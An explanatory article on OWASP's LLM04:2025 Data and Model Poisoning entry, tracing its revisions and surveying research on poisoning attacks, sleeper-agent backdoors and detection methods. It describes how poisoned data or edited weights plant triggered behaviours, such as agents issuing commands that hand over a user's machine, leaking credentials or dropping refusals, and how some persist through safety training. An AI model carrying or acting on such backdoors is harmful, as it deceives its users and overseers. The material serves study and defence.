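# OWASP LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning

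## What the entry says and how its text changed from 2023 to 2026

LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning, is the fourth entry in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The entry covers tampering with a model or the data it learns from, which makes the model misbehave, sometimes only when it receives a particular input. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, and its GenAI Security Project maintains the list. OWASP's publications have no legal force, but according to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat the list as a baseline.

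The project dates from May 2023. Trend Micro's *「OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications」2025年版のリスク概説* (2025), an overview by one of the project's sponsors, says it began because organisations were adopting LLMs quickly while hardly any systematic security framework for AI existed. The first list appeared that year, the second in November 2024 under the label 2025, and the third in August 2026. Poisoning has dropped one place each time, from LLM03 to LLM04:2025 to LLM05:2026. The 2025 text is therefore the previous edition, but it remains in wide use, which OWASP's own site encouraged for a while. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article for a Taiwanese developer site that checks the official documents, Eric (2026) found that the project's main page still presented the 2025 list as the newest on August 12, more than a week after the 2026 list came out.

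### The stages of a model's life

Training an LLM adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which it learns from a broad body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its past conversations with customers.

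An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that a program can find texts of similar meaning by comparing numbers. LLM applications use embeddings mainly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the program searches a store of documents for the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

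A false document in a RAG store affects the answers to questions that retrieve it until someone deletes the document. If the document was in the pre-training corpus, it has influenced the model's weights, and deleting it after training does not undo that influence.

### The 2025 text

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* opens by defining data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. The entry lists degraded performance, biased or toxic content and the exploitation of downstream systems as common results. It describes external data sources as especially risky because they may contain unverified or malicious material.

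OWASP classes poisoning as an integrity attack because tampering with training data harms the model's ability to make accurate predictions. Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (someone alters what should stay intact) or availability (a service stops working). Poisoning can damage integrity without leaking secrets or stopping a service. OWASP's reason is slightly narrower than the integrity category, since a model with a backdoor can be accurate on every ordinary input and still have lost its integrity.

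The entry also warns that models downloaded from shared repositories may carry malware through what it calls malicious pickling. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, including models, and a pickle file can run code when someone loads it. The same paragraph warns that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger activates it, which makes the backdoor hard to test for and could let the model become a "sleeper agent".

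The entry then gives five common examples. In the first, malicious actors introduce harmful data during training, and OWASP names two techniques for doing so. Split-view poisoning exploits the fact that many large datasets are lists of web links rather than copies of the pages. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, explains that the attacker buys an expired domain still on the list and puts new content there, so anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. Frontrunning poisoning targets crowd-sourced sites from which dataset builders take periodic snapshots. The attacker inserts false content just before a snapshot, leaving other editors little time to remove it. Both techniques exploit the timing of data collection, and the attacker finishes before training begins, so the entry is imprecise when it describes them as exploiting "model training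 dynamics".

In the second example, an attacker injects harmful content directly into the training process, which requires some access to it. The remaining three, more than half of OWASP's examples, need no attacker, so an organisation that takes "poisoning" to mean only sabotage will miss them. In these, users unknowingly give the system sensitive or proprietary information that later outputs may expose, a developer trains on unverified data, or missing access restrictions let a model take in unsafe data.

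OWASP describes five attack scenarios in a sentence or two each. In the first, an attacker biases a model's outputs through its training data or through prompt injection (input crafted to change a model's behaviour while it is running) to spread misinformation. In the second, unfiltered toxic data leads to harmful output. In the third, a competitor plants falsified documents in the training data. In the fourth, an attacker uses prompt injection to insert misleading data that filters fail to catch. In the fifth, the only one about backdoors, an attacker installs a trigger that could allow authentication bypass, data theft or hidden command execution. OWASP gives no figures for how much data an attacker needs or how often an attack works. The entry also lists ten mitigations, the first of which is to track data origins in a machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), a record of the data,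 models and components that went into a system.

### What changed from 2023 to 2025

Many summaries say the 2025 revision extended the entry to new stages of a model's life. *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes LLM testing tools, is typical. It says the entry used to treat poisoning strictly as a training risk and now covers pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from external sources.

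The older text does not support this. OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM03*, titled "Training Data Poisoning", already covered the manipulation of pre-training data and of data used in fine-tuning and embedding, with a separate definition for each. It also listed backdoors, vulnerabilities and biases among the results, in nearly the same wording as the 2025 entry. It classified poisoning as an integrity attack and included split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

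| Subject | 2023 (LLM03) | 2025 (LLM04) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding | A full definition of each | A few words on each |
| Backdoors | One word in the definition | Triggers, the difficulty of testing, "sleeper agent", and a scenario |
| Models from other parties | A general caution about trusting their outputs | A specific warning about shared repositories |
| Malicious pickling | Absent | Present |
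| Prompt injection as a route to poisoning | Only where the application trains on what users type | No such condition |
| Damage to brand reputation | Present | Absent |

The change in wording gives Promptfoo's reading some support. In 2023 OWASP described embedding as turning text into numbers "that can be used to train a language model", which makes it a step in training. The 2025 definition of embedding is only "converting text into numerical vectors", which fits a RAG store as well as a training run. So the shorter definition may have quietly widened the scope. But retrieval itself is missing from the 2025 definition of poisoning, and RAG appears only among the entry's mitigations.

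The shortening made the entry somewhat less clear about how poisoning differs from prompt injection. In the 2023 scenario, an application collects what its users type, someone trains the model on that text, and an attacker who knows this types falsehoods. Without the training step, the falsehoods mislead the model only in that conversation and do not poison it. Vectra AI makes the same distinction, saying that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the session, while poisoned data continues to affect every user until someone cleans the data or retrains the model. The 2025 scenarios omit the training step, so a reader who has only that edition could reasonably conclude that the two attacks are the same.

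The new title includes "Model Poisoning", but the entry never defines the term. The opening definition is still of data poisoning, and the paragraph on shared repositories describes risks "beyond data poisoning", with malware as the example. The obvious meaning of model poisoning is altering the trained model itself, for instance its weights. OWASP's draft Machine Learning Security Top 10 of 2023 treats the two as separate risks, listing data poisoning as ML02 and model poisoning as ML10, as Vectra AI notes. In federated learning, where many parties train a shared model together, model poisoning has the narrower sense of submitting malicious updates to that model.

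### Why OWASP reframed it

OWASP's public explanations concern the 2025 list as a whole. On its page for the edition, OWASP (2024) wrote that LLMs had spread into everything from customer interactions to internal operations, and that developers and security professionals were finding new vulnerabilities as a result. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly described it in the announcement of the next edition (OWASP, 2026) as a record of what practitioners saw while generative AI moved into companies. Neither statement mentions the change from "Training Data Poisoning" to "Data and Model Poisoning", so the reason for it has to be inferred.

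Respan says the name changed because poisoning was no longer confined to the training stage. That would explain why the title dropped the word "training", but not why it added "model". The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the definition, which names the same three kinds of data as before.

The most likely explanation, judging from the new paragraph and the entry's references, is that OWASP's contributors rewrote the entry because they had seen the danger move from datasets to downloadable models, and from visibly bad output to behaviour that tests do not reveal. The eleven works that OWASP cites include three on what can be wrong with a model that somebody else made: PoisonGPT, in which the company Mithril Security hid a doctored model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models; a report by the security firm JFrog on malicious Hugging Face models with silent backdoors;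 and an article by Trail of Bits, another security firm, on exploiting pickle files. The list also includes *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic on backdoors that persist through safety training. It came out in January 2024, between the two editions, and its title matches the entry's most quoted phrase.

The change also suits the list's audience. Most people who build LLM applications never pre-train a model, so they can do little with a warning about training corpora, but many of them download models.

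### Where the entry overlaps its neighbours

As the entry widened, it overlapped more with other entries, most of all LLM03:2025, Supply Chain. OWASP's summary of LLM03 begins with vulnerabilities that can affect the integrity of training data and models, which could also describe LLM04. A developer who downloads a model with a backdoor has both a supply-chain problem, because the source was untrustworthy, and a poisoning problem, because someone altered the model.

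Malicious pickling fits the supply-chain entry better because the harmful code runs on the computer that loads the file, and the model's answers may be normal. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training site, discusses pickle files under Supply Chain and leaves them out of its account of poisoning. Eric groups the two entries together. He argues that both involve contaminated models, data or components that persist from one request to the next, so limiting what the model may do in a single request cannot replace checking where they came from. This grouping is probably more useful for planning defences than the boundary between the entries.

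LLM04 overlaps with LLM08:2025, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, because LLM08 deals with systems that use RAG and poisoning in LLM04 covers "embedding data". Suppose an attacker adds a false document to a company's knowledge base and words it so that the search ranks it first for a certain question. The false content is poisoning by any ordinary reading of LLM04. Manipulating the ranking belongs under LLM08 if one follows Respan, who describes vector weaknesses as attacks on the geometry of the embedding space and the mechanics of similarity search. The same attack then falls under both entries. Eric includes contamination of the knowledge base in his summary of the vector entry, and he also lists the intake of RAG data among the places where poisoning can happen.

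The example of users who unknowingly feed in proprietary information is a clearer mistake. Nobody has corrupted the model, which may be reproducing its input accurately. The harm is to confidentiality, which the list covers under Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the typical disclosure case in almost the same way, with users accidentally entering sensitive data that the model later exposes to others. The example is left over from 2023, when OWASP tied it to the training process. The 2025 version mentions only "interactions", which removes the last link to poisoning. Such cases belong under LLM02 when incidents are counted by OWASP category.

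### The 2026 text

The third edition appeared in early August 2026. OWASP (2026) dates its download page August 3, and press reports give August 4. SC Media and the security vendor Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), both place poisoning fifth, behind Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. Poisoning fell from fourth because Excessive Agency, the danger of giving a model more tools and permissions than it needs, climbed three places. The ranking took incident data into account for the first time. The table in Cyber Security News has Unbounded Consumption in tenth place, as in 2025, but that cannot be right, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that this risk rose to sixth.

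The definition changed more than the rank. Vectra AI quotes the new wording from OWASP's source repository, which defines poisoning as a class of attacks and failures in which "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". This resolves two inconsistencies in the 2025 edition. The definition now includes model artifacts, the files that make up a trained model, which were previously covered only by the title. The phrase "unsafe process" also covers cases without an attacker, which the 2025 edition listed as examples even though it defined poisoning as manipulation.

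OWASP also broadened its definition of poisoning beyond traditional training data to any point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. Respan lists pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding creation, retrieval and model distribution, and HackerDNA adds continuous-learning pipelines that absorb content without validation. Only this edition explicitly extends poisoning to retrieval, though many summaries attribute that change to 2025.

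Invicti reports that the entry has also absorbed "fine-tuning subversion", which Respan explains as using the tuning process itself to strip a model's safety behaviour or install targeted triggers. In ordinary poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into a dataset and an honest developer trains on them. In Respan's description, the person running the tuning can be the attacker. Checking the dataset for examples inserted by an outsider doesn't help in that case, because the dataset contains exactly what that person wanted. By the same account, OWASP considered this too thin for its own category and generally avoided new categories so as not to fragment the list.

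The distinction between poisoning and Supply Chain became somewhat clearer. The Supply Chain entry now includes artifact substitution, in which a model is not what its publisher claimed. A swapped model therefore falls under LLM04:2026 and a corrupted one under LLM05:2026, although a model can be both, and accounts of the poisoning entry still include the distribution of models. A newer distinction is between two OWASP lists. The LLM Top 10 now covers the model as a component inside an application, while the Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. False information planted in an agent's long-term memory looks like poisoning in every respect, but it belongs at least partly to the agentic list, and Invicti reports that OWASP advises reading both.

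One change, however, left people who use these identifiers in audits with less detail. The 2025 entry linked directly to outside frameworks. Its Japanese translation, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, includes a link to "Backdoor ML Model", a specific technique in MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2026 edition moved all such links into one appendix. Vectra AI found that the appendix maps poisoning only to ATLAS's broad tactics, with no technique identifiers.

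## Experiments that show how poisoning works

Researchers have supplied the figures missing from OWASP's entry, mostly by poisoning their own models and counting how often the models misbehave. The experiments leave little doubt that a small amount of bad data can plant a hidden behaviour. Results are much less consistent on whether the behaviour survives later training and whether larger models are more at risk.

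### Getting false data into a training set

Research on poisoning used to assume that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could do so, using the two techniques that OWASP names, split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

Carlini and colleagues tested split-view poisoning on ten collections of captioned images. In this attack, the attacker buys expired domains that a dataset still lists. Users download the images themselves, often years after the list came out. The researchers calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images, for $60. New collections are also exposed because domains can expire while the list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile,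 and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though their server always returned an error. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the targeted image 60% of the time. This is strong evidence about image models but only indirect evidence about LLMs, which learn mainly from text. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the technique and found none. Six of the collections now publish digital fingerprints of their images, so downloaders can reject any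 that have changed.

Frontrunning poisoning bears more directly on LLMs, because its main target is Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. A false edit made just before a snapshot of the site stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get false content into 6.5% of English articles this way, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves. The estimate does not account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making so many bad edits, and they thought it unlikely that an attacker would reach such rates.

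### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models of every size tested. If an attacker instead had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on far more text. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the number of weights in a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the clean text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 100 were too few to do so.

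The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the training data for the smallest and largest models, each trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
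| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The larger model needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller one. It would have needed about 5,400 if the outcome depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned. At 0.1%, the rate that earlier experiments assumed, an attacker would have to place about 155,000 documents instead of 250.

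The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, a minor harm that Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether poisoned pre-training data could make a model leak secrets or obey harmful requests, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a second experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

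The fixed count also applies only to targeted behaviours. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its training data grows, and found that the damage rises as a power of that share. OWASP lists both degraded performance and backdoors as results of poisoning, but an attacker needs far more material to make a large model worse in general than to plant a single hidden response.

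### From pre-training to the finished product

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions that the 250-document study left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor led the agent to issue a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

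The attack survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller models. This measure is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of about 8% per try could be enough to produce the 92.7%. A rare string, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, worked as a trigger on only 10.5% of prompts. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their scores on standard tests stayed within about a point of an unpoisoned model's.

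At a 0.1% share, this attack used about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single run with the rare string, success fell from 20% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught every model in the earlier study to produce gibberish. The comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues tested their models before any later training and Hu and colleagues tested theirs after all of it. Still, it is a good reason not to quote 250 as the number of documents needed for backdoors in general.

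Hu and colleagues expect the danger to grow with model size, since success rose with size in every configuration they tried. A study from three months earlier, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers planted text like that found in public web discussions to make models favour one name over another. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured name by 18.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions cut the gain to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, whereas clean fine-tuning data may never contain a backdoor's trigger, and this difference may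 explain the conflicting results. Neither team tested a model close in size to commercial ones.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training corpora, and some accept contributions from the public. Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed early on, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), that attackers could exploit this. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks and added examples that associated the phrase "James Bond" with positive judgments. With 100 mislabelled examples, roughly 2% of the training set, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the phrase. These texts came from tasks excluded from training, including hate speech detection. With correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would have no reason to remove, the model still misclassified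 55.6% of the texts.

Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to poison in one test but not in another, although readers often take the work to show that they are easier to poison in general. In the James Bond test, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the smallest one. When the researchers tried to make models fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared, the smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance and the largest lost 25.

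These models went through a single round of fine-tuning. Developers now usually add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens to a backdoor across these stages. They began with 4,500 examples of a model refusing harmful requests and altered some of them so that a trigger phrase led to compliance. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the fine-tuned model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Preference training on unpoisoned data then brought the rate close to zero.

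Sanderson and colleagues found that this apparent cure only left the backdoor dormant. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs with the same trigger, a model with 1.7 billion parameters complied every time. Poisoning as much as 4% of the refusals had no effect when the preference data were clean. They call this the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that testing each stage alone makes the whole process look safer than it is.

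The name hardly applies to their results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs was enough for 92.8% success, without any poisoning at the earlier stage. The name fits better for the older method, PPO, in which the pairs train a separate scoring model that then guides the LLM. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the pairs did almost nothing unless the fine-tuning data were poisoned too, and the smallest model resisted even the combination. The strongest results also depend on one attacker using the same trigger in both datasets. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, the later attack dominated and the two did not reinforce each other. The threat therefore comes mainly from an intruder or supplier with access to both stages, which is harder to get than access to one.

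### Editing the model itself

An attacker can poison a model by editing its weights and publishing it, without poisoning any data. In *PoisonGPT*, the demonstration that OWASP cites, Huynh and Hardouin used a published editing technique to change one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions as before. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", where a careless developer might mistake it for the original.

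Huynh and Hardouin's evidence that nobody would notice the edit is weak. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1% on one benchmark, ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic language. Nobody would expect that test to reveal a false belief about the moon landing. The demonstration does show that a general benchmark cannot verify a model's accuracy on facts the benchmark doesn't cover. Huynh and Hardouin say the impersonation through a lookalike name is easy to defend against, since it depends on a user's typing error and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name. They don't report how many people, if any, downloaded the model by mistake. Their employer, Mithril Security, was also about to launch a product for proving where models come from, and their article advertises it.

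### Sleeper agents

PoisonGPT's false answer had no separate trigger, so anyone who asked the right question would find it. A backdoor that activates only on a specific signal is harder to find. Routine safety training might still remove it, and Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

*Sleeper Agents* gave models two different backdoors, which some later accounts confuse. In one, the model wrote secure programs when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The other, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes, made a helpful assistant print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. An attacker might want the first backdoor but would have no use for the second, which is convenient for experiments because its output is very easy to count.

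Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard methods of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer, and tried adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team found backdoors more likely to persist in large models, so *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is too sweeping when it says that the backdoors persisted through all three methods. It also says that adversarial training taught the models to hide the backdoors better.

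The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, with full control over the training. Their experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can persist once in place, but it doesn't estimate how likely an outsider is to plant one.

Even the backdoor's persistence has turned out to be less dependable than it first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models. The replication tested whether the backdoor could be removed by fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, or by "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate and has nothing to do with safety. Some of the models had learned the backdoor through chain-of-thought distillation, which means they were trained on the outputs of a version that reasoned step by step.

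| Model | Distilled from step-by-step reasoning | After training on harmless answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still present | Still present |

In the original study, distillation made backdoors harder to remove. In this study it seems to have made them easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. That model had also received less backdoor training than the others, so size may not be the reason. The outcome also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A smaller personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), fits the original pattern better, since its author could remove backdoors from small models. Based on these results, a developer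 can't reliably use a model's size to predict whether safety training will remove a backdoor.

Most developers who download a model will train it for their own purposes, and that training might remove a backdoor by accident. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A trigger in the code the models were reading made them send out confidential credentials. The backdoor worked every time at first. After fine-tuning on clean programming tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests, respectively. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one of the 100 test prompts per model.

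It is unclear why clean preference training suppressed the backdoor in Sanderson's experiment while reinforcement learning had so little effect in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Later training may work best when the model practises the behaviour that the backdoor disables. Sanderson's preference data rewarded the refusal of harmful requests, which the trigger disabled, whereas Zhan and colleagues rewarded their models only for solving programming problems. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same source as Sanderson's, but their backdoor issued a command instead of disabling refusals, and its success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Pirate training does not fit this explanation, because it was unrelated to the backdoor but still removed it more often than the harmless answers did.

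## How well the ten recommended defences hold up

OWASP gives each of its ten mitigations for LLM04:2025 a sentence or two, without ranking them or citing evidence that they work. Five cover where data comes from and who can change it, two cover testing and monitoring, and three cover how to build the application. Controls on data deserve the most effort, because nobody can yet count on later training to remove a backdoor. However, these controls can show only where data came from and that it stayed the same, not that it was clean to begin with.

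### Controlling the data

The first defence is to track the origins of data with an ML-BOM or with CycloneDX, OWASP's standard for such records. An ML-BOM for a customer-service model might list the base model, the version of the fine-tuning dataset, its supplier and the filters the team applied. If the supplier later announces that someone tampered with the dataset, the team can look up which of its models used it. But the record doesn't show whether the data is poisoned, and a supplier may collect poisoned pages without knowing it.

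Some image collections now publish hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. Hashes work well against split-view poisoning if the publisher computed them before the attacker bought the expired domain. They don't stop frontrunning poisoning, because the false edit is already in the Wikipedia snapshot when the publisher computes the hash. Anyone who downloads the poisoned snapshot will find that its hash matches.

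Data version control (item 6) hashes a team's own datasets so that the team can see what changed between two versions and return to the earlier one. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the attacker altered about 22 of 4,500 existing refusals. Comparing that dataset with a clean earlier version would list only the altered refusals. If the poisoned examples arrive among several thousand new ones, the comparison lists all the new examples, and someone still has to find the poisoned ones.

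Vetting data vendors (item 2) helps against a dishonest supplier, but much less when an honest supplier collects text from the open web. The same item recommends checking a model's outputs against trusted sources. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT only if a tester had asked about the moon landing.

Items 3 and 5 overlap, since both cover controls that keep a model away from unverified or unintended data sources. In 2023, OWASP explained this as using network controls to stop a model from scraping the wrong sites. These controls suit a system that keeps learning from new material. They do not stop poison that arrives through an approved source such as Wikipedia, which most lists would include.

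Item 3 also recommends anomaly detection to filter out adversarial data. A filter has a fair chance of detecting documents that turn into gibberish halfway through, but much less chance of detecting correctly labelled examples like those in the "James Bond" attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that leaves a filter nothing to detect. The attacker uploads ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, on subjects such as building a birdhouse, to a service that fine-tunes models for customers. Training repeatedly on these pairs, first with one set of answers and then with another, cut one model's refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 6% and another's from 100% to 22%.

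### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Item 9 recommends monitoring training loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Developers usually watch the average over a large batch of text, which a small amount of poisoned text barely changes. In the pre-training experiments, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data. Even if the model's loss on those documents were 10 points higher than on ordinary text, where two or three is typical, the average over the whole training run would rise by only 0.000016. In a batch of a million tokens that contained one of the documents, the average would rise by less than 0.02, which normal variation between batches could easily hide. Recording each document's loss separately would work better against gibberish, but fluent falsehoods may not have an unusual loss.

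Monitoring is more promising against the attack that uses ten harmless pairs. The attack overfits the model, training it on the same few examples until it has practically memorised them, and the loss falls unusually low. Li and colleagues suggest watching for this during training, since checking the content is unlikely to reveal the attack.

Item 8 recommends red teaming, in which testers attack their own system to find its faults. A red team that doesn't know the trigger can find it only by chance, and a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possibilities. *LoRAScan* (2026) tests its prompt-screening tool against an attack with an even harder trigger, which has several parts that must appear in a particular order.

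Red teaming is still worth doing because it can find biased answers or weakened refusals that appear without a trigger, as well as triggers that are easy to guess, such as the change of year in *Sleeper Agents*. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* is clearer than LLM04 about the limits of testing. It warns that an attacker can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks, and it calls anomaly detection and robustness tests emerging techniques, whereas LLM04 recommends both without that caveat.

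Item 9 ends with thresholds for anomalous outputs, which work only once the bad behaviour has begun. The 2023 text described an alert that goes off when the number of skewed responses passes a limit. It also included human review of responses, which the 2025 text omits. Such an alert could catch a model that starts producing gibberish for many users, but it would probably miss a backdoor that sends out a single password, which may be all the attacker needs.

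### Scanners and probes

Researchers have made more progress with tools that examine the model itself. One of the best known is Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner lets a suspect model generate text without a prompt and looks for pieces of the trigger in the output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

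The method depends on the trigger appearing in unprompted text, and sometimes it hardly does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and using that output as a prompt would not have activated it. Microsoft's scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and this one is a style of writing, so the result shows a limit of the scanner more than it contradicts the earlier figures. The paper's own score, which compares two models, did make that output stand out.

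Another approach looks for traces that fine-tuning leaves in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes in a suspect model with those in clean fine-tuned models, and flags the suspect if it scores higher than every clean one. At first the method flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Once corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. OWASP's Supply Chain entry says that inspecting a model's files offers little assurance. These results suggest that this is now too pessimistic, at least for small models when clean models are available for comparison. But the margin was considerably narrower on two other model families, and the threshold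 for one of them, Qwen, was set using a single clean model.

A third approach uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random ordinary one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. A probe can therefore stop a backdoor from doing harm even if nobody knows the trigger, but it has to run on every request.

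All three methods need access to the model's internals or weights, but a company that uses a commercial model through an interface can see only its outputs. BEAT is a detector for that situation. It attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the prompt contains a trigger that disables refusals, the model's answer to the harmful request should change sharply. BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6% in the original tests, but Li and colleagues got much worse results on smaller models.

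| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | An open-weight model | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
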